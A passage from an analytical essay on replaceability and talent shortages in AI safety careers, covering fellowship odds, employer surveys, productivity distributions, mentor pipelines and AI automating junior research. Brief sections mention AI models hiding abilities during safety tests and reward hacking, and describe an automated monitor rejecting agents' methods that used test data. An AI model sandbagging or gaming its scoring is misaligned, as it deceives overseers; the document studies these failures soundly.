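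I would not conclude that recruiters should talk up replaceability instead.

The 2015 apology was for the opposite mistake, putting good people off with a simple story about displacement. Another commenter doubted that any wording could warn most applicants without also deterring the few whom organisations most need. Publishing the numbers of places and applicants would at least let people judge for themselves.

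### A fellowship application in pounds

Pivotal tells applicants that it expects to accept about 3.5% of them, and it offers a calculator to help them decide whether to apply. The calculator takes the value of getting in, subtracts the income the applicant would give up, and multiplies the result by her chance of success. It then adds a small amount for what she learns by applying and subtracts the value of the time she spends applying.

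One of Pivotal's examples is an undergraduate who thinks she has a 2% chance of getting the fellowship. It would pay her £7,500, and she would give up £3,000 from part-time work. She puts the intangible value, both to her career and in the good she would do, at £8,000. The application takes four hours, which she values at £20 each, and Pivotal values the information she gains at £10.

0.02 × (£7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = £180

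So she should apply. But the calculator has no entry for what another applicant would have done with the place. Suppose that the whole £8,000 stands for good done to the world, and that the next-best candidate would have done all of it:

0.02 × (£7,500 − £3,000) + £10 − £80 = £20

If he would have done half of it, as MacAskill assumes of a typical graduate, the answer is £100. She should apply in every case, but for different reasons. The last £20 comes from the stipend, which would otherwise have gone to somebody else, so it gives her a reason to want the place but doesn't suggest that AI safety gains if she gets it.

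Replaceability matters more to people who would give up more to take part. Pivotal's other example is a professional with a 10% chance of being accepted, who would give up £16,000 in salary and values the intangible benefits at £10,000. If he qualifies for the senior stipend of £9,500 and spends three hours applying at £60 an hour, his result is also £180. But if the £10,000 consists entirely of the good he would do for the world, the result falls to zero once other applicants would have done just 18% of that good.

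Subtracting the full £8,000 from the undergraduate is harsh because it ignores the second half of the net-effect formula. If the person she displaces then does something worth £4,000 to the world, and her part-time job does no such good, her result rises from £20 to £100. It would also rise if she were a better researcher than the person she displaces.

Pivotal says that by applying you slightly reduce other applicants' chances and greatly increase your own. That is true, but if the programme will fill the same 25 places anyway, your gain equals their combined loss. The undergraduate's 2% chance, spread over 700 rivals, lowers each rival's chance by about 0.003 of a percentage point, which is too little for any of them to notice.

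## The case that strong hires still add value

Many employers find that their first choice is often much better than their second, even when hundreds of people apply. If they are right, an excellent researcher can add a lot by joining a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants.

### The best applicant and the runner-up

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?*, a 2019 blog post, examines this disagreement with a spreadsheet. It assumes that applicants' productivity follows a particular distribution, draws a random pool of applicants from it, and compares the best with the second best. Repeating this with larger pools shows how the gap changes as more people apply.

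Human height roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most people are near the average, with about two-thirds within one standard deviation of it, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. If productivity is distributed like height, the gap between the top two applicants shrinks quickly as the pool grows and levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations. Losing the best applicant would then be only a modest setback.

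Income and academic citations are more like a log-normal distribution, in which a few people have far more than everyone else. To model this, 80,000 Hours drew scores from the normal distribution and raised e (about 2.72) to the power of each score. Someone who scores 1 produces 2.7 units of work, someone who scores 2 produces 7.4, and someone who scores 3 produces 20, so small differences between high scores become large differences in output. In this version, the gap between the top two applicants widens as more people apply.

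A bigger pool contains more people who come close to the best applicant, which narrows the gap between them. But it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, which widens the gap. Which effect is larger depends on sigma, the standard deviation of the scores before the conversion. 80,000 Hours found that at a sigma of 0.4, the size of the pool doesn't change the gap. A bigger pool widens the gap when sigma is higher and narrows it when sigma is lower.

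80,000 Hours concludes that when ability varies enough, more competition makes the top candidate less replaceable. This is true of the amount of work an employer loses if she declines the job, but not of the share. The table shows typical results for a sigma of 1, with the average score at each rank converted into units of output.

| Applicants | Gap between the top two scores | Best applicant's output | Runner-up's output | Gap in output | Runner-up's output as a share of the best |
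|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 4.66 | 2.72 | 1.94 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 12.28 | 8.57 | 3.71 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 25.57 | 19.18 | 6.39 | 75% |

An employer that loses its best applicant and hires the runner-up loses more than three times as much work when it has 1,000 applicants as when it has ten. But the runner-up in the larger pool would do 75% of the best applicant's work, compared with 58% in the smaller one, so by that measure the best applicant is more replaceable. The amount of work lost is what matters to the world, and it supports 80,000 Hours' advice that people who might be excellent should apply even when hundreds of others have.

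The post has many caveats. Its author was very unsure which distribution is right, and had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors. People who would be terrible at a job and people who could get a more senior one both rarely apply, so applicants may vary less than the general population. The model also draws late applicants from the same pool as early ones. Late applicants might be worse, because the people best suited to the job applied at once, or better, because the best people are busy and need persuading. Errors in scoring would shrink all the gaps.

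A larger pool also makes it harder to be the best applicant. According to the post, someone one standard deviation above average has a 10% chance of being the best of ten applicants, and someone two standard deviations above average has the same chance among 100. The second figure is right, but the first should be about 21%. Either way, the first person's chance falls to almost zero in a pool of 100, and applying takes her just as long.

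One organisation told 80,000 Hours that this didn't match its experience at all, because it had lots of similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. But it was hiring ten people at once, so the hard choice was between the tenth and the eleventh. In the log-normal model, the gap between those two is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. A fellowship that fills dozens of places is much more like this organisation than like an employer hiring one person.

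### A programme with 120 places

Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, which is close to the size of MATS's summer 2026 round. Assume also that their ability is normally distributed and that the programme scores everyone accurately, though real programmes make mistakes. We can then work out how much the programme would lose if a given fellow had not applied.

1. The programme admits 120 ÷ 2,200 = 5.45% of applicants.
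2. In a normal distribution, 5.45% of people are more than 1.602 standard deviations above the average, so that is the cutoff.
3. The average score of the people above a cutoff is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people above it. Here that is 0.1105 ÷ 0.0545, or about 2.026.
4. Near the cutoff, there are 2,200 × 0.1105 = 243 applicants per standard deviation. Neighbours in the ranking are therefore about 1 ÷ 243 = 0.004 standard deviations apart.

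If the last of the 120 fellows admitted had not applied, the first person refused would have taken the place and done the work 0.004 standard deviations worse. That difference is too small to notice, so the last fellow is almost fully replaceable. About 22 of the fellows are within 0.1 standard deviations of the first person refused, and they are not much harder to replace.

The average fellow scores 0.424 standard deviations above the first person refused (2.026 − 1.602). The best applicant would typically score about 3.46, almost 1.9 above that person. So a programme can choose almost arbitrarily at the cutoff and still gain a good deal from most of the people it admits.

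An applicant usually doesn't know where she would rank. If she is a random draw from the same pool, she has a 5.45% chance of getting in and would then, on average, be 0.424 standard deviations better than the person she displaces. Her application therefore adds an average of 0.0545 × 0.424 = 0.023 standard deviations to one fellow's performance. This gain is tiny, but it adds up over many applicants. If the pool doubled to 4,400 and the newcomers were just as good, the average fellow would score 2.30 instead of 2.03.

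The value of these score differences depends on how score translates into useful research. If output is log-normal with a sigma of 0.4, the 120 fellows produce on average 20% more than the first person refused. With a sigma of 1, they produce 67% more. In either case, the last fellow admitted produces at most 0.4% more than the first person refused. Heavy tails therefore give the top fellows a much bigger advantage but barely change the advantage of the last one admitted.

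This covers only the work done in the fellowship. As with Maya and Tom, the full effect also depends on what the displaced person does instead.

### What employers say a good hire is worth

In several surveys, employers have estimated how much their staff are worth in money. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), leaders of effective altruism organisations said how much money they would need today to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work, for them or anyone else, for the next three years.

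The median answer for a junior hire was $450,000, up from $250,000 a year earlier. For a senior hire it was $3 million, up from $1 million. Both figures are far above typical salaries, and the answers varied widely. For a junior hire, a tenth of respondents gave $60,000 or less and another tenth gave $3.2 million or more.

In the same survey, 18 respondents said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI (a research nonprofit in Berkeley). Their median answer was $2.5 million.

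Such large estimates of a hire's value can be reasonable. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives the example of GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who made its recommendations a few percent better could be worth millions of dollars over three years.

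But neither question was about replaceability. The first compared keeping an employee with losing her after the employer had already found, trained and come to trust her. The second was about adding a person who would not otherwise exist, so she displaces nobody. An employer could give a very high answer to both even with an equally good candidate waiting.

The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* is much more useful here. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism. It asked them to imagine a typical hiring round and say how much money would exactly make up for getting their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty.

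| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| To accept the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| To accept an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| First figure as a share of the second | 33% | 31% |

On these averages, about a third of the value of filling a post comes from hiring the first choice rather than the second. Taken literally, the averages imply that an employer would be about as happy with its first choice working two-thirds of the week as with its second choice working full time.

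A third is probably too high for a typical employer, because a few very large answers pull the averages up. Rethink Priorities also compared each respondent's two answers. At the median, the loss from leaving a junior post empty was five times the loss from hiring the second choice, and for a senior post it was four times. The gap between the first and second choice is therefore about a fifth of the first choice's value for a junior post and a quarter for a senior one.

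Employers' own estimates imply that a fifth to a third of the value of a new hire's work would have been lost without her. This is between MacAskill's assumptions of a tenth for his imaginary doctor and a half for a typical graduate. It contradicts the claim that a new hire adds almost nothing, but it also means that most of the value would have been there anyway.

These answers are rough. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some told Rethink Priorities that the questions about hires were too hard. Two respondents commented under the published results that they had felt rushed. The organisers had chosen guests mainly for their role in decisions about effective altruism's branding and funding, so the head of an AI safety research team might answer differently.

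Employers also have reasons to exaggerate the gap between their first and second choices. High figures make their staff and their own work look more valuable. They often work with the first choice and barely remember the second, and admitting that the two were interchangeable would mean admitting that much of the hiring round was a waste of time.

### If hires are worth so much, why not hire faster?

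When 80,000 Hours published its survey, readers noticed that organisations claimed to value staff at hundreds of thousands of dollars above their pay, yet were hiring slowly and rejecting people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours offered four explanations in its 2019 reply.

The simplest explanation is that the estimates were wrong, which 80,000 Hours thought quite likely. Most respondents had probably thought for only a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than how the organisation would adapt, or what its managers would do with the time they had spent on her. The estimates could also have been too low, because respondents might have worried that high figures would discourage donors, or forgotten that a junior employee may later become a manager and help the organisation grow.

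Some organisations could also raise money easily. If a charity already has all the money it can use, its director may demand a huge sum before parting with an employee because extra money is of little use to him. The figure then reflects how little he values donations. This affects Rethink Priorities' ratios less, because both answers are in dollars, so a low value of money inflates both.

Another explanation is that hiring is slow and risky. Finding, testing and training someone can take over a year, and if she is a poor fit, the employer must start again. Open Philanthropy reported that in a 2018 round for research analysts, it usually couldn't tell who was a good fit until about two months into a paid, in-person trial. Someone who has already been through this process is worth more to the employer than an equally able stranger, so an employer can value its current staff highly and still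 be reluctant to look for more.

Only the remaining explanation directly supports the case for strong hires. It is that the people these organisations hire are much better than the people they could have hired instead, and that the cost of managing them magnifies the difference. 80,000 Hours gives an example with made-up numbers, in which each employee takes up management time worth $100,000 a year:

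| Candidate | Output | Management time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

A produces only 36% more than B but adds five times as much net value. If A turns the job down and B takes it, the employer keeps 73% of the output but only 20% of the net value. It has no reason to hire C, even though C does $100,000 of useful work a year. This answers the objection, because an employer in this position would pay a lot to keep A and still turn away competent people.

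The example depends on management costing nearly as much as the work is worth. If management cost $20,000, A would add $130,000 and B $90,000, so A would be worth 1.4 times as much as B instead of five times. There is some evidence that junior posts can be close to the original example. Rethink Priorities put the median value of a second-choice junior candidate at $95,000, and noted that this might barely cover the cost of hiring anyone.

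In the forum post *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization*, a founder makes the same point from experience. He argues that organisations that train people for the field often focus on numbers, while he needs top hires.

80,000 Hours did not know how much each of its four explanations contributed, and advised job seekers not to rely on the exact sums. I think that advice is right, because the surveys are decent evidence that employers see a real difference between their first and second choices but don't reliably measure how big it is.

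### How much researchers differ

If some researchers produce far more than others, and programmes can tell who they will be, the best applicants are hard to replace. A distribution is "heavy-tailed" if a small number of people account for a disproportionate share of the total. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 review of the evidence by Max Daniel of Coefficient Giving and Benjamin Todd, compares fields by the top 1%'s share of the total.

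Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for over 80% of the total market value. Science is much less concentrated. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of citations and write about 4% of papers.

Daniel and Todd probably understate how much more unequally output is distributed in science than in ordinary jobs. They estimate that the top 1% of workers in ordinary jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, produce 3% to 3.7% of the output, which would make writing papers hardly more unequal than cooking. Those figures are surely too high. In a normal distribution, the top 1% can produce 3.7% of the total only if the standard deviation is about as large as the average, and then about one cook in six would have negative output. Daniel and Todd warn that they hadn't carefully checked all their spreadsheets.

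If scientific output is log-normal, a 7% share for the top 1% corresponds to a sigma of about 0.86, and a 4% share to about 0.58. Both are above 0.4, the point in the 2019 model at which a larger pool starts to widen the gap between the best two applicants.

However, these figures describe careers after the fact, and some of the differences are luck. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, uses the example of a lottery to show that an employer should care only about differences it can predict. A lottery produces a few huge winners, but nobody would pay extra for a particular ticket beforehand. If luck explained half the variance in the logarithm of scientists' paper counts, the sigma for the predictable part would fall from 0.58 to 0.41, almost exactly the turning point.

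Some of the differences are predictable. Among mathematicians, International Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later publications. Across several disciplines, past citations predict future citations and prizes such as the Nobel.

There is also reason to expect large differences between researchers in complex work. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A researcher who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 35% of her projects, while one who does so 95% of the time will finish 60%. Small advantages multiply in the same way if good research needs intelligence, effort and social skill together. If the effects of these qualities were added instead of multiplied, researchers would differ much less.

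Daniel and Todd guessed that predictable performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work, but they called this debatable, and their review made them slightly less confident. Evidence about other highly skilled jobs is mixed. The 2019 post mentions evidence that doctors' output is normally distributed, but a meta-analysis cited by Daniel and Todd found that output in jobs such as physician and attorney did not appear to be normally distributed.

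Claims about extreme stars need particular care. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, argue that the evidence for one popular claim of this sort does not support it. (A power law is a distribution whose tail can be even heavier than a log-normal one.)

### Why citations may exaggerate the differences

Much of the evidence on scientists comes from citations, which partly measure fame. Researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, so a paper with a small early lead can pull further ahead even if it is no better than the others.

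*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) tries to separate talent from luck. In its model, a scientist's impact depends on how many papers she writes, luck, and a personal factor called Q, which is estimated from the success of her earlier work. If Q measures ability, able scientists produce much more influential papers.

M. V. Simkin doubts that Q reflects talent. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, calculated a correlation of only 0.19 between Q and winning a Nobel Prize, and suggested that a high Q may reflect skill at marketing. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that a model in which citations spread by random copying could produce similar patterns even if researchers were equally talented.

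The second result shows that we can't infer differences in ability from the pattern of citations alone. The first looks less damaging given *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021), which reports that five of the 25 scientists with the highest Q had won a Nobel. The paper's cutoff implies that fewer than 1% of the whole sample had won one, so the top scorers were over 20 times as likely to be winners. Q seems to capture something that prize committees value, though fame may impress them too.

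Early funding can lead to more funding in the same way. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis studied biology and computer science faculty competing for American research grants, along with fighter pilots, swimmers and fencers. They note that heavy-tailed success is common in human competition, but that it is often unclear whether it comes from fairly accumulated skill or from early winners taking a disproportionate share of the rewards.

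Citations may also be a poor measure of value in AI safety, since a widely cited paper may do little to make AI safer and a useful internal experiment may never be published. The citation figures describe scientists who have published for many years, while fellowship applicants are just starting their careers. Daniel and Todd found that differences tend to be larger in more elite groups, so the figures may overstate the spread among beginners.

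Todd's 2021 summary suggests that in a field like research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. The citation figures support a somewhat smaller increase. With a sigma of 0.86, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th multiplies output by about 1.5, and moving to the 95th doubles it, without adjusting for luck or fame. Switching to a career where someone would produce twice as much is still well worth it, if she can identify that career in advance.

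## The case that the shortage is of senior people, not juniors

Even an excellent junior researcher needs someone to help her choose a question, spot mistakes in her experiments and tell her when to drop an idea. If few people in AI safety can do that, a research group may have to reject applicants it would otherwise hire. More juniors would then only increase the number of applicants turned away, and the field would gain more from people who can run teams.

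### What hiring managers told MATS

Most of the evidence for this view comes from interviews. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS. He concluded that many talented juniors are entering the field but that organisations have too few senior people to supervise them, even when there is money for more staff.

Teichman thinks this is why employers are so selective. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team lead can spare ten hours a week for supervision, and that a beginner needs five of them while an experienced researcher needs one. The lead can take on two beginners or ten experienced people. A beginner who did just as much research would still take five times as much of the lead's time. So employers look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost at once, most of whom are experienced.

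A lack of supervisors doesn't limit hiring everywhere. Teichman found that some larger organisations had senior staff with time to spare but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. He also distinguishes between two kinds of safety job at the big AI companies: researching new ideas, and adding the successful ones to products without making the products worse at anything else. The companies mostly fill the second kind with senior software engineers they already employ, so a recent fellow has little chance of getting one of those jobs, however many supervisors there are.

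The study has limits. Teichman did all the interviews himself and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, so we don't know how many of the 23 people held each view. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews were about governance. Most of the interviewees were senior, and senior people may notice a lack of colleagues like themselves more readily than the promise of applicants they have never worked with.

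MATS also has a stake in the answer, since it trains juniors and its report ends by asking for donations to its next programme. The conclusion that juniors are already plentiful is more believable because it is slightly awkward for MATS to publish. The report's claim that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring deserves more suspicion because it supports MATS's case for funding.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

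MATS had done a similar study in early 2024, with 31 interviews lasting between half an hour and two hours. In its EA Forum report, MATS sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results of each to design the next. Connectors link theory and experiment to come up with new lines of research. Amplifiers understand research well enough to do it, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating.

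Suppose a team wants to know whether an AI model hides its abilities during safety tests. A connector might work out why a model would do this and what evidence would reveal it. An iterator might run forty versions of the test in a month. An amplifier would make sure that five iterators didn't duplicate each other's tests.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterators | High at most organisations | Still the strongest preference, but employers expect AI to do much of this work |
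| Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations interviewed expect it to rise within two years |
| Amplifiers | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance and policy |

Someone who worked on the 2024 report wrote in the comments that many interviewees wanted something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. These employers couldn't use the iterators until they had the managers. The same person estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said the team considered managers its most important hires at the time.

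MATS began that study to test the common claim that a lack of research leaders is the main constraint on AI safety. It found the claim only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, people skills often mattered more than deep research insight. Small groups usually had plenty of ideas from their founders already. So "senior" can be a misleading word for what is missing, since a capable manager with a modest research record may be more useful than another visionary.

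MATS and similar programmes attracted many beginners who hoped to become connectors, although few employers wanted inexperienced ones. But employers' answers may understate the need for connectors. One commenter compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A connector who starts a new research group creates jobs there, but no existing employer would have advertised a vacancy for her.

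Forecasts of demand are less reliable than reports of current needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked, though he thought they were broadly right. The 2024 interviewees had disagreed about future needs. In under two years, connectors went from the least wanted type to the one employers expected to need more of. Since a connector takes years to develop, a student who chooses her specialism based on the latest survey may well find that demand has changed by the time she finishes training.

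### Managers, operations staff and grantmakers

In her spring 2026 review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek extends the argument beyond researchers. She considers research managers particularly hard to find, and points out that they don't need to be great researchers. Senior operations staff, such as a head of operations or a chief of staff, are scarce too. Without someone to organise recruitment, contracts and payroll, an organisation may be unable to take on several researchers it would otherwise hire.

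Żurek suggests that few of the hundreds of applicants for these jobs fit because employers want people who are both experienced and committed to AI safety, while most candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people without the commitment. Employers can hire from outside the field for jobs in finance or law, but they usually want someone running a fellowship to already know the field's organisations, people and arguments.

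The shortage of grantmakers is the easiest to quantify. Żurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and together give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million divided among 60 people is over $3 million each a year. Some promising projects go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them.

But a shortage of grantmakers isn't necessarily a shortage of senior people. Foundations often hire juniors for these posts, and a beginner with good judgement may be able to relieve the shortage directly. A grantmaker told Żurek that moving an accomplished senior person into the job usually takes too much away from their other work, and that a committed young person who learns on the job is often the better choice. That grantmaker also started young, so this isn't a neutral opinion. Still, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has written that even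 junior colleagues could help develop its strategy for technical grants.

The review doesn't independently confirm what MATS found, because it relies heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd. Żurek says so herself, and adds that she had been around the field for only four months.

Experienced people from outside the field often struggle to find paid work in it. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to move into the field from freelance web design. Career advisers told her that organisations needed her skills. She redesigned websites for two of them without pay, took courses and went to conferences, but still had no paid contract. A commenter with more than 20 years in communications had been told much the same and had not found the supposed shortage either.

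Another commenter thought people should say that AI safety lacks "highly skilled generalists" rather than generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire some, could not find a good way to say this in a job advertisement. He worried that the word "senior" would put off talented young people, and that asking for "highly skilled" people would mostly test applicants' confidence.

Employers may also be looking in the wrong places. Żurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders existed outside AI safety. A reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed such people for decades, and wondered whether AI safety was content with the people it already had.

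So the shortage is mostly of people who have both experience and knowledge of AI safety. An organisation can teach AI safety to an experienced manager or wait for a junior to gain experience, and teaching the manager should be much quicker. The 2024 interviews suggest that this works, since organisations had often successfully hired amplifiers with little background in the field. Kidd, on the podcast Into AI Safety, called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building. If he is right, the field could relieve much of the shortage without training more junior researchers.

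### A surplus now and a shortage later

If the field relies on its own juniors instead, the supply of supervisors can grow only slowly. Suppose there are 100 mentors today, and assume that:

- each mentor trains 1.2 people a year
- 20% of those people become mentors three years later
- no mentor leaves, and nobody becomes a mentor by another route.

The figure of 1.2 matches MATS's summer 2026 cohort, which had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The 20% and the three years are guesses.

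Each year's new mentors come from the people trained three years earlier. If *M* is the number of mentors and *t* is the year, then:

M(t) = M(t − 1) + 0.2 × 1.2 × M(t − 3)

If *g* is the factor by which the number of mentors grows each year, this becomes g³ = g² + 0.24, which gives g = 1.174. The number therefore grows by about 17% a year and doubles in a little over four years. If 40% of trainees become mentors instead of 20%, it grows by about 29% a year. After ten years, the field would have around 500 mentors at the 20% rate and around 1,270 at the 40% rate.

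The number of applicants can grow much faster than that. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of applicants to MATS grew by an average of 68% a year. If the number of applicants across the field grew at half that rate, 34%, while places grew at 17% along with the mentors, then after five years there would be over four times as many applicants but only 2.2 times as many places. The number of applicants per place would have nearly doubled.

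The surplus of applicants won't prevent a later shortage of supervisors. The number of people who can supervise in 2029 depends on how many people get training from mentors in 2026, and the thousands who apply that year without getting any don't add to it.

The growth rate is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Growth in mentors per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 4.3 |
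| 40% of trainees become mentors | 29% | 2.7 |
| Each mentor trains 3.15 people a year | 35% | 2.3 |
| Trainees take six years to become mentors | 13% | 5.7 |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 10% | 7.4 |

In the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or 3.15 fellows per mentor. Raising this ratio would leave mentors less time for each trainee, though it looks like the easiest improvement. When MATS surveyed its alumni, the mentors who had given them less value were generally the ones with very little time. If the heavier load cut the share of trainees who become mentors from 20% to below 8%, the field would end up with fewer mentors than before.

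The same survey suggests that fellows also learn from each other. 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said this of the other fellows. Learning from peers doesn't take up a senior researcher's time, so a programme may be able to add some people without adding mentors in proportion.

### The value of a future supervisor

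If the shortage is of supervisors, a junior's main contribution may be the chance that she becomes one. The MATS commenter who estimated that a manager makes room for five to ten people also guessed that the manager is responsible for about half of their output. By these estimates, a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided the organisation couldn't have hired those people without her.

Suppose Maya, the researcher from the earlier example, has a 20% chance of becoming such a manager. On average, that chance is worth the output of 0.5 to 1 employee a year once she has had time to gain experience. Going by the median answers in Rethink Priorities' survey, an employer would lose only about a fifth of a junior hire's work by taking its second choice instead. By this measure, Maya's possible future as a manager is worth at least twice as much as the research she adds now.

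But Tom, the next-best candidate, might also have become a manager. If his chance is also 20%, Maya adds no managers by taking his place. If his chance is 10%, she adds between 0.25 and 0.5 of an employee a year, which is more than the 0.2 she adds through her own research. Replaceability therefore applies to future supervisors as much as to current researchers, and Maya's expected contribution as a supervisor depends on how much more likely she is than Tom to become a good one.

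This gives programmes a reason to prefer a slightly weaker researcher who would be a much better manager, but it is unclear whether they do. MATS, for example, gave soft skills only 15% of the score on its main technical track in summer 2026. Its 2024 report had warned against strongly disfavouring amplifiers, and a heavy emphasis on research skill could easily have that effect.

### Whether AI will take over junior work

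Juniors may lose their usual way into the field if AI systems learn to do the work. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected organisations to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Some teams at AI companies already used AI agents to build whole software features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could see when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted what the AI wrote, and somebody later had to rewrite it.

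Anthropic has tested how much alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) AI agents can do alone. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten well-known problems, including sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, and reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

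For each problem, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these five proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to an automated monitor, which rejected methods that used the test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small AI model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

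Chen and colleagues measured how far a method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. If a model starts at 40% and a method raises it to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten problems. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on one of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

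Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour in model use, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training hardware, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

The contest was unequal because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods on each problem and kept the best. Luck must also have raised some of the winning scores, since the highest of 150 noisy measurements tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

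The headline comparison also overstates the agents' advantage. In Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%. But the 20% is an average over six human ideas, while the 85% counts only the agents' best method from each run. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

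An earlier experiment at Anthropic is another reason for caution. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and the agents again outperformed people. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production. In a test closer to production, the August study had agents work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

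Running many experiments to improve a score is close to what iterators do, so the August study is bad news for juniors who can offer only that. It isn't clearly good news for senior people, though. MATS's interviewees expected good judgement about what to research to become more valuable as AI improves, but when Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, the two groups did about equally well. However, the study used only problems with ready-made tests, which much of AI safety lacks.

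### Young workers outside AI safety

Data on the wider American job market fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for millions of workers. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

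The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more young people leaving. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* suggests that AI may be doing the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

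They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The gap is also little direct evidence about AI safety, since MATS and Pivotal both took on more juniors over much of the same period. It may affect the field more immediately by increasing the number of applicants, because young programmers who can't find ordinary jobs have more reason to try for a fellowship.

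### Cheap execution and the supply of seniors

AI could also make juniors more useful. If an agent can write the code and run the experiments, a beginner with a good idea can test it without a team. Chen, the first author of Anthropic's August study, was in the company's fellowship programme, and the study covered 1,601 methods, far more than a junior researcher could have tried by hand.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) presents an economic model in which a junior can do half of a firm's tasks in 2022 and 57% of them in 2035. The 2035 figure rises to 70% if the firm uses AI to record what its senior staff know. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements, but they show how AI might move work from seniors to juniors as well as the other way round.

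Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* starts from the observation that juniors traditionally do menial tasks in exchange for training. *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species*, Kellogg Insight's account of their work, explains that AI makes an apprentice less valuable to her employer by doing those tasks itself. AI also raises the limit on what a trainee can do. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much there is left to learn.

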